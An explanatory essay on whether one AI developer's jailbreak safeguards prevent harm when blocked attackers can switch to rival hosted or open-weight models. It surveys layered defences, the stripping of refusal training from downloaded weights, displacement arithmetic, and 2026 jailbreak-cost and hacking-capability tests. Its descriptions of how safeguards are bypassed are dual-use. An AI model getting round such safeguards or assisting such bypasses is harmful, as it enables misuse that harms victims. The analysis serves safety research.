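# Does one AI company's protection against jailbreaks reduce harm when attackers can use other models?

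## What do a company's safeguards do, and who might get past them?

Large AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks for anyone who opens an account, including a few people who mean harm. The company that trains a model, its developer, therefore adds safeguards, which are measures that make the model harder to misuse. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, screens conversations with filters, and closes the accounts of people who keep making them. But if one company stops an attacker, they can try another company's model, or download one and run it privately, so it is unclear how much harm any single company's safeguards prevent.

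The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than a hundred experts, describes AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented. Systematic figures on how common they are remain scarce. The report also finds growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. The concern about chemical and biological weapons is mostly precautionary. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

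### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model the company had released that June, grades jailbreaks by what the attacker gets. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the safeguards would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

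Universal jailbreaks worry researchers most because a harmful project usually requires answers to many questions. Someone who gets one forbidden answer by luck has to start again with the next question. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that repeatedly produces harmful and accurate information. Once an attacker finds one, each answer takes almost no effort to get until the developer notices and fixes the vulnerability.

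*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one subject area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Testers need a cut-off, but this one is a convention. A jailbreak that worked 70% of the time would not count as universal, but it would still be very useful to a patient attacker.

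No developer promises to stop every jailbreak. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic's stated aim is to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). It makes sense, then, to think of a safeguard as increasing the time, money or skill an attacker needs.

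### The layers on a hosted model

Most people use a model through a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. The host is often the company that developed the model, but it can be a different one. Anthropic both trains and hosts Claude, for example, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to it through their cloud services. Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's machines, so the host can add safeguards at several points. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, lists these safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5: refusal training, real-time filters, action against accounts, and identifiers attached to requests that arrive through other companies' software.

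The first safeguard is refusal training, which happens before release. Developers show the model examples of declining a dangerous request, then reward the kinds of answer that human or AI raters prefer. This works against people who ask plainly. However, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that refusal training changes the model's surface behavior and leaves its underlying abilities in place. A jailbreak can therefore still reach the dangerous knowledge. Developers can train harder, but then the model starts to decline ordinary medical questions. OpenAI has tried to soften that trade-off by making refusals depend on the user. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a model that refuses a wider range of requests from people the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

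Filters are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model itself, that read requests and answers and block whatever looks dangerous. An attacker has to get past both the model and the filter. But a filter has little information about the person making a request, so it can't easily distinguish a defender looking for software flaws to fix from a criminal looking for flaws to exploit. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block a wide range of requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and accepted that programmers doing routine debugging would trigger the filter more often. Biology is easier in this respect. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards tend to hold up better in areas with fewer innocent uses, and the biological misuse it tested was among the best defended. A filter can also miss a harmful project if each step looks innocent on its own.

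Monitoring is meant to catch such projects. Software searches past conversations for patterns of misuse, staff review the doubtful cases, and in severe ones the host can go to the police. The Frontier Model Forum notes that human reviewers are harder to fool than software, but they are slow and expensive to scale up, and they read conversations that users thought were private. Monitoring after the event cannot take back an answer, but it can reveal a new jailbreak, which the developer can then block for every user at once.

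Banning an account doesn't by itself stop the attacker from opening a new one, so how well a ban works depends on how much the host knows about its customers, which is often not much. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to shut out everyone. Identity checks would make bans harder to evade, but they would take some privacy and convenience from honest users, and a criminal with a stolen identity may still pass them. Some developers go further and limit certain abilities to vetted customers, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced hacking skills.

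Developers stack these layers because each one misses some harmful requests. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their failures were independent, only one request in a thousand would pass all three. That estimate is roughly right for careless users, but too low for attackers who study the whole stack and build an attack to match. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which attacks designed to break each layer defeated several layers together.

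### What a download takes away

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. Meta's Llama models and many models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are open-weight.

When someone runs a model at home, no company can filter their requests, read their history, close their account or ask for their passport. Refusal training remains in the weights, but it is easy to remove. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed it from a series of Llama 3 models, which are old by now. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the modified ones complied with up to 95%. The models' scores on a test of related scientific knowledge barely changed, which supports the point that refusal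 training hides abilities rather than removing them. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. This seems to survive tampering better, but they can't be sure they have found all of it.

A developer can fix a hosted model for all users as soon as it learns of a new jailbreak, but it can't fix or recall the copies on other people's computers. Websites that distribute models can delete a dangerous one, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant obstacle for casual misusers. Determined misusers will still find a copy elsewhere.

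Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators, which people can download, have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Better filters on a hosted chatbot do little to prevent this.

Open-weight models can still have safeguards. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people will prefer to pay a host to run them, and the host can add its own filters, monitoring and bans. The same model may therefore have strong safeguards at one host and none at another, whatever its developer intended.

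### The people who try

Attackers differ in skill, money and patience, so a barrier that stops one person may only delay another by an afternoon. In a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, Anthropic scores expertise in the harmful work separately from expertise in handling AI models. An attacker may have one without the other, such as an experienced hacker who is clumsy with a chatbot or a teenager who collects jailbreaks but has no idea what to do with the answers.

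Curious novices have little skill of either sort, spend nothing and give up early. Refusal training alone probably stops most of them. They matter because a model can greatly increase their chance of success, an increase that researchers call uplift. In one comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus that non-experts with only the internet had. Writing a protocol is a long way from carrying it out, but the result shows why developers care about novices. Novices can also use jailbreaks that other people have posted online. Some intend serious harm, and Timm and colleagues cite lone attackers who used models to plan mass shootings and bombings.

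A criminal who works for profit will spend a few days or a few hundred dollars on a jailbreak if he expects to earn it back, and he will drop the model once he finds something cheaper. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Such criminals have good reason to compare models, because the cost of breaking the leading ones varied more than a hundredfold in FAR.AI's tests.

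A well-funded group or state can employ experts, use its own computers and spend months on an attack. It can search for new jailbreaks full-time, open accounts through front companies, or adapt a downloaded model. The layered safeguards on a hosted model are unlikely to keep such an attacker out permanently, but monitoring may expose the attacker, which can be very valuable.

Real attackers do not always fit these types. Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, reportedly trains its members to jailbreak models so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The group is as patient as a state but lacks a state's laboratories. Losing access to a capable hosted model might hurt such a group more than an intelligence service with its own engineers.

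### Will a blocked attacker go elsewhere?

An attacker who is blocked on one model and turns to another is switching. People who doubt the value of a single company's safeguards assume that every blocked attacker will switch. FAR.AI came close to this view in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which launched its ranking of safeguards under the line "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Taken literally, that line would mean that a company that hardens its own model protects only its reputation as long as one weak rival stays on sale. People who defend safeguards reply that every barrier helps, because each one takes effort to get past and makes a few attackers give up.

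The argument that attackers will just go elsewhere is most plausible for tasks like writing a fraudulent letter, which many models can do well enough. Switching works only if the attacker knows which model has the weakest safeguards, can get access to it, and finds it capable enough for the task. A novice who quits after two refusals never finds out which model that is. For the hardest tasks, the least protected model isn't capable enough. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5, to a few trusted partners in June 2026, it described the model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. A less capable model without safeguards is no replacement for that.

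A company's safeguards don't protect the victim if the attacker knows of an equally capable model he can easily switch to. A refusal delays him by a minute, while the filter still gets in the way of programmers who trigger it by accident. The company also can no longer monitor the attacker once he leaves, and if he has moved to a downloaded model, no host can monitor him either.

The UK AI Security Institute takes a position between the two. It accepts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse, but argues that strong ones on the most capable and most widely used systems can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common, which gives everyone else time to prepare. This is a narrower claim than "every barrier helps", because the Institute argues only for a delay, and only from safeguards on the leading models. How much harm one company prevents depends on how many of the attackers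 it stops switch to another model, and on what that model can do for them.

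## Does blocking an attacker on one model reduce the total harm?

If a company made its model impossible to misuse, attacks using that model would fall to zero, but some attackers would switch to another model and others would carry on without AI. Successful attacks harm victims whatever tools the attackers use. A safeguard's protection is therefore how much the total number of successful attacks falls when a company adds the safeguard and everything else stays the same.

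### Counting successful attacks

Estimating the fall in total harm requires an assumption about how attackers behave. The simplest useful one is that each attacker compares his options (model A, model B or no AI), takes into account the difficulty of getting past each model's safeguards, and picks the option with the best chance of success. Real attackers are less systematic, but those who choose badly do less damage, so the assumption tends to understate how well safeguards work.

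Suppose people make 1,000 attempts at some harmful project each year (these numbers are invented). Without AI, 0.5% of the attempts succeed, or five. With model A, 3% succeed. If A has no safeguards, everyone uses it and 30 attempts succeed, 25 more than without AI. If A's developer then adds a safeguard that nobody can get past, the number of successes depends on what model B can do and who switches to it.

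| Situation | Successful attacks | Prevented, out of the 25 that A adds |
|---|---|---|
| A has no safeguard | 30 | 0 |
| A is guarded; everyone switches to a weaker B (1% succeed) | 10 | 20 |
| A is guarded; everyone switches to a B as good as A (3% succeed) | 30 | 0 |
| A is guarded; B is as good as A, but 30% of attackers give up AI instead | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| A and B are both guarded | 5 | 25 |

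(Half an attack makes sense as an average over many years.)

Even if every attacker switches from A to B, A's safeguard prevents most of the harm when B is much less capable, because B doesn't help them much. If B is as capable as A and everyone switches, the safeguard doesn't reduce harm at all. FAR.AI's statement about the weakest model is right in that second case, but badly wrong if the model with the weakest safeguards is also much less capable.

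Two numbers settle the result for a perfect safeguard. Let *s* be the share of blocked attackers who switch to B, and let *r* be B's uplift as a fraction of A's. The share of A's added harm that the safeguard prevents is then

1 − *s* × *r*

A raises the success rate by 2.5 percentage points and the weaker B raises it by 0.5, so *r* is 0.2. If every blocked attacker switches to B, the safeguard still prevents 80% of the added harm. If B equals A, *r* is 1, and the safeguard prevents only the harm that attackers who don't switch would have added. The share of attackers who switch, *s*, therefore makes little difference when B is far behind, but it matters more as B catches up.

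Real safeguards don't stop every attacker. Suppose half the attackers get past A's safeguard and succeed as often as they would without it, while the other half move to the weaker B. Then 20 attacks succeed, and the safeguard prevents 10, half as many as a perfect one would.

More often, a safeguard takes up some of the attacker's time. Suppose each attacker has 100 hours, and his chance of success is proportional to the hours he spends on the project itself. If jailbreaking A takes 50 hours, his chance with A falls from 3% to 1.5%. He still uses A, because the weaker B would give him only a 1% chance. If the jailbreak takes more than about 67 hours, he switches to B, and making A even harder to jailbreak doesn't lower his chance of success any further.

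If B is as good as A, that limit is zero, because any delay at all sends the attacker to B. This changes if switching itself takes time or effort. Suppose finding B and getting it working takes 20 hours. The chance of success with B is then 2.4% instead of 3%, so 24 attacks succeed and A's safeguard prevents six.

This arithmetic treats all attackers alike, which can overstate the safeguard's benefit. The people who give up AI after a refusal are probably the least dangerous. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attempts come from skilled people who succeed 12% of the time with either model, and the other 900 attempts succeed 2% of the time, so the total is still 30 successes. If the 300 who give up AI all belong to the less skilled group, the safeguard prevents 4.5 successes instead of 7.5. On the other hand, some people who give up AI will drop the project altogether, and others may try only because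 an easy, unguarded model is available. The arithmetic leaves out both effects, and both increase the safeguard's benefit.

It also doesn't show which company deserves the credit. When models A and B are equally good and neither has safeguards, guarding only one prevents no attacks, but guarding both prevents 25 a year. Each company could correctly say that adding safeguards alone would make no difference, but if both therefore added none, 25 avoidable attacks would succeed each year.

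### When would a rival make a safeguard pointless?

Several companies' safety policies contain a version of this reasoning. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) identify three conditions for it to hold. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company could lower its own safeguards to match without adding to the total risk of misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

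The condition about awareness can fail because companies don't always publicise what their models can do, so an attacker may not realise that a model able to help him already exists. He may also choose a famous model over an obscure one that would serve him better. If the company behind the famous model lowers its safeguards, he succeeds where he would otherwise have failed, even though a more dangerous model was already on sale. An experienced criminal is less likely to make that mistake, since he can ask around or read published rankings of safeguards.

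The difficulty of switching to another model is a weaker reason to keep a safeguard. Williams and colleagues concede that it is probably low in most cases, and opening an account with another chatbot takes only a few minutes. Their main exception is moving from a hosted model to a downloaded one, which may require powerful hardware and some technical skill. Those requirements would stop many novices but few organised groups.

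The third condition concerns attackers who combine models, whereas the arithmetic above assumed that each attacker used one model at a time. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that combining models can add harm even when each of them is safe on its own. Suppose that A and B each give a 3% chance of success but together give 4%. With both models open, 40 of 1,000 attacks succeed. If A's developer takes A out of the combination, 30 succeed, so its safeguard prevents ten attacks even though everyone knows about B and can switch to it without difficulty. This benefit depends on the safeguard taking A out of the combination. A's developer may have good safeguards and still fail to do that, because a model can be safe on its own and still add to the harm.

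So there are good reasons to doubt all three conditions, and if any one of them fails, A's safeguard prevents some harm, though it may be very little. For example, if 2% of attackers have never heard of B, an equally good model, and go without AI instead, the awareness condition fails, but A's safeguard prevents only half an attack a year out of 25. Williams and colleagues rate how likely each condition is to hold, but they have no data on how many attackers fail to find the rival model or don't bother to switch to it.

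The argument that attackers will switch models also applies only to people who seek harmful help. Williams and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply to accidents. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad health advice didn't choose that chatbot for its weak protections. Every company that drops its protections against such accidents exposes more people to them, whatever its rivals do.

### Does crime move when someone blocks it?

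Criminologists call this kind of switching displacement. They have argued for decades about whether robbers just move to a nearby street when the police make one street harder to rob, as many people assume they do.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situation in which it happens, to make it harder, riskier or less rewarding. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. About 26% of the checks found signs of displacement, and 27% found the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell in places or among targets that the project didn't cover. For 13 of the studies, they could compare the crime that moved to another place with the crime that the project prevented. When crime did move, the amount was on average smaller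 than the amount prevented.

Later reviews pooled the size of the effects instead of counting studies and reached much the same conclusion, that benefits spread to nearby areas at least as often as crime moved there. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes a case similar to the identity checks an AI company might use. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other crimes.

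The 26% figure is the share of checks that found any movement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it would be a mistake to use it as *s* in the formula. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, which explains how Guerette and Bowers coded their data, the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and many studies had designs too weak for a confident answer. Nearly half the checks were only for crime moving to another place. The closest match to changing AI models is tactical displacement, in which an offender commits the same crime by other means. Evaluators looked for it only 49 times and found it 11 times.

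The explanations for why crime is displaced may apply to AI better than the numbers do. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether suitable opportunities are close by. Career criminals tend to move elsewhere, while opportunists tend to stop. People who steal for money look for something else that pays about as well. If AI users follow the same pattern, a safeguard prevents less harm than the number of attackers it blocks would suggest.

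AI users would probably switch targets more readily than burglars do. Much of what keeps burglars from moving is physical: they prefer streets near the ones they know, just as drug dealers risk conflict if they set up on another gang's corner. Another chatbot is one browser tab away and works in much the same way, and the company that runs it usually welcomes new customers. But an attacker may gain less from switching than a burglar does, because a burglar who moves one street over finds similar houses, while an attacker who leaves the most capable model has to use a worse one.

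The crime studies have two further weaknesses as a guide to AI. First, they mostly cover common offences, in which opportunists play a large part, so they are weak evidence about the handful of very determined people on whom the risk of a biological attack depends. Second, they can miss displacement to distant places or other kinds of crime. An evaluator who watches the neighbouring streets won't notice that an offender has taken up internet fraud, and an AI company similarly has trouble seeing what an attacker does after leaving its service.

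Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic, are a closer comparison. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, customers need little skill, and many similar services compete. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest services, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the consequences using four separate sets of attack records.

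Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the first police operation, then recovered within about six weeks. The police may not have caused all of that drop, since attacks often dip around Christmas. In a second operation in May 2023, police seized another 13 addresses, with no clear effect on attacks.

However, the customers did not move smoothly. Just over half of the services seized in December came back, typically within a day and under almost the same name, but their new web addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Vu and colleagues also ran the notice page that replaced the seized sites, and it recorded visits from roughly 653,000 IP addresses. Of these, 75% visited only one seized site and 25% visited several. One customer's software was still sending attack orders to a seized service months later.

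This gives some support to the doubt about awareness, because many customers seem to have known only one supplier. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because some of those visitors may have gone on to a service that the police had not seized, which the notice page would not have recorded. Other customers evidently found another service, since the attacks came back. Vu and colleagues trace much of the recovery to small new services, while the biggest surviving ones hardly grew beyond their earlier trend.

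In the formula, *s* isn't fixed. It appears to have been well below 1 just after the seizures, and it rose as customers moved to other suppliers, including new ones. If AI users behave the same way, a safeguard on one of several equally good models will prevent some attacks at first and fewer over time. That fits the UK AI Security Institute's view that safeguards buy time, though six weeks isn't much. The police had also done more than any AI company can do by refusing requests. They closed dozens of suppliers at once, arrested several people, and set up fake services to make customers nervous.

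### From the effort of a jailbreak to an estimate of risk

A developer can test how long it takes to jailbreak its model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the difficulty is knowing what that time means for risk, and so whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The Institute and several partners have proposed a method for doing this. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an imaginary developer whose model could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

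The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests like those a real attacker would need to make. It then pays testers to get answers to them, and records how many requests each tester has completed after each hour. The testers may use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks that other people have posted online. Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer lets testers continue and adds hours to their recorded time. A separate team estimates how many hours to add for each ban by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then plots a curve of the number of answers an attacker gets against the effort spent getting past the safeguards.

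The next step converts effort into harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the damage from a successful one, *D*. They also estimate the chance of success after an attacker has spent time *t* on the project, *p*(*t*), and how attackers vary in the time they are willing to spend, *f*(*t*). The expected damage per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the damage each success does and the average chance of success. The developer calculates this for a world without its model and for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

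In the formula, safeguards slow the attacker down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he needs 100 answers and can use five a day. With an unguarded model, he finishes in 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, he finishes on day 50, with the same chance of success he would have had on day 20. The safeguard reduces harm because many people will have quit by then, but it does nothing against someone willing to continue indefinitely. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how patient the experts believe attackers are.

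Testing continues after release, because someone may publish a universal jailbreak at any time. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example settings. The yearly risk crossed the limit three months after the safeguards failed completely, because a novice's project takes a long time. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The method works poorly for harms that take only a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues describe their formula as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

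Clymer and colleagues' analysis leaves out rivals' models almost entirely. Testers may use them as tools, but attackers never switch to them. The analysis compares the risk with that in a world where the developer has not released its own assistant. It assumes that novices will make the same requests of the guarded model as of the unguarded one, in the same order, and will only spend longer getting past the safeguards. Under the equations, taken literally, a very strong safeguard could even push an attacker's chances of success below what they would be without AI, because he keeps struggling with the model when he could have used books instead.

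A developer can defensibly leave out rivals when it wants to know how much risk its own model adds, but the answer doesn't measure how much harm its safeguards prevent. In the invented example, a perfect safeguard cuts the successful attacks that A adds from 25 to none. The safety case's result would be the same whether five, ten or 30 attacks succeeded afterwards.

To account for attackers switching models, the developer would need to know how much each serious alternative raises an attacker's chances and how much effort it takes to get past that model's safeguards. Ideally, the same testers would try the same requests on every model. The developer would also need to estimate how many attackers know about each alternative, how much time they lose by switching, and what they could gain by using several models together. The formula would then assign each attacker the option, including using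 no AI, that gives him the best chance in the time he is willing to spend.

Researchers can test rival models to measure their abilities and safeguards, but they can't recruit a representative sample of would-be terrorists to see how many would switch models when blocked. They would have to estimate that number from records of real misuse and a good deal of guesswork. Any estimate of the attacks prevented would also go out of date quickly, because a safeguard that prevents 20 attacks a year while the nearest rival model is weak may prevent almost none once that rival has caught up.

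## What could an attacker turn to instead?

Tests from 2026 suggest that the safeguards on several rival hosted models, and on the best open-weight ones, would barely slow down an attacker whom one company had blocked. But the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones (whose weights the developer keeps private) by roughly four to seven months in hacking. That gap largely determines *r*, the replacement's uplift as a fraction of the guarded model's.

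### How hard is it to jailbreak a rival's model?

In July 2026 FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues adapted 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random to imitate an attacker who has the tools but doesn't know which combinations work. One experienced tester put together another 500 by hand to imitate a practised attacker.

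The team tried the jailbreaks on 360 harmful requests, 72 on each of five topics: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and hacking. To save money, it first tested each jailbreak on eight requests per topic and dropped it from any topic where fewer than half succeeded. It tested the remaining jailbreaks on 24 requests per topic, again requiring at least half to succeed, and then on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal on a topic if it reached FAR.AI's threshold of 75% in this last round. Software graded the answers, counting only those that complied with the request, stuck to the subject and contained specific harmful details.

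| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 hand-built ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the hand-built jailbreaks were universal for at least one topic on Grok 4.5, so an experienced attacker would hardly have to search for one.

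The costs in the table are the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an even lower average, $24, for hacking requests to Grok 4.5. Someone who needs just one reliable jailbreak should expect to pay more than the average, partly because many of the jailbreaks found were similar and he has to check that his own works. Timm and colleagues modelled such an attacker, who tries each candidate on eight requests, discards any that succeed on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. He would spend between $102 (for chemical weapons) and $206 (for hacking) on Grok 4.5, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those sums wouldn't deter a criminal who expects to make money.

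The true cost is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and counts only what the host charges for each request. It leaves out account bans, which Clymer and colleagues' safety-case method tries to include. The attacker must send about a hundred dangerous requests to confirm a single jailbreak, and the host can read all of them. But if the attacker posts the jailbreak online, the next attacker can use it for free until the host fixes it.

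The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't rule out working jailbreaks. If 1,000 random tries all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand of all the combinations work. From this, Timm and colleagues calculate that a random search would cost at least $14,200 per topic, if there is a universal jailbreak to find. But three in a thousand of the 100 million combinations is 300,000, so many working jailbreaks could exist that a cheap search would miss. The imaginary novice in the safety case had up to $30,000 and might be able to afford a longer search.

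FAR.AI also left out jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more to run but work better against strong defences. Skilled testers still get through eventually, although Davies reports that better safeguards have made their work much harder. Jailbreaking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore expensive but far from impossible.

Biology was the only topic on which the random search failed against all four models. Building jailbreaks by hand didn't produce a universal one for biology on Grok 4.5 either, although it had produced ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. This is hard to reconcile with the launch post, which says $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", unless the biology answers came too unreliably to count.

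Grading errors may explain part of the good result in biology. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the grading software had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks, more than on any other topic. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate must have been lower for some jailbreaks, since ten passed on Grok 4.3, but the software could still have missed a few universal biology jailbreaks.

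FAR.AI's test also doesn't show how useful the answers were, because the graders checked whether an answer was specific but not whether it was correct or would have raised anyone's chance of success. In earlier research, jailbreaks tended to make a model's answers worse, which would have made switching to a badly guarded model less attractive. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable, so it would be unwise to rely on it to deter attackers.

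The ranking seems to hold across tests. F5 (2026), a company that sells security products and publishes its own index, also placed Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom in August. Results for earlier versions are similar. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while its random search found more for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3, despite Grok 4.5's improvement in biology. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences, most of which the companies have described publicly, and FAR.AI has based a proposed minimum standard on those methods. However, all these results date from the summer of 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and a single improved filter at Google or SpaceXAI could change the ranking.

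### Do open-weight models put up any resistance?

Open-weight models give an attacker even less trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of the strongest for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), and refusals hardly hindered the testing. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally declined a hacking task, but the testers easily got past that. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the same month. The model attempted the attacks that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), set for it, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

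Z.ai, another Chinese company, seemed more cautious with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The delay doesn't appear to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards on (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

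Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so a reader might discount their result somewhat. But the security firm Irregular found much the same. GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Better refusals wouldn't have helped for long anyway. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals that could still do most of its normal work.

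An attacker who can run such a model on his own machines can therefore get past its safeguards with almost no effort or money, and is limited instead by what the model can do.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to reach a level of ability that the best closed models already have. AISI measured it by giving models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks range from ones suited to a technical person with little security experience to ones that require an expert with at least ten years of it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

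AISI's other test was a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because the next step is too hard or because the model loses track of a long plan. Together, the tests show a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

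Open-weight models improved in July with Kimi K3 but remained well behind the best closed models. In the joint evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 ten times on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it six and seven times out of ten.

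An attacker can retry. Ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, give about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that a long run on the simulated network, The Last Ones, costs $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while on a real network the first failed attempt might alert somebody.

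The joint evaluation also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, an attack that takes advantage of a flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious kind of exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so for 20 on average.

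The testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores measure what an attacker would gain by jailbreaking those models. An attacker who can't jailbreak them and uses Kimi K3 instead gets a much less capable model.

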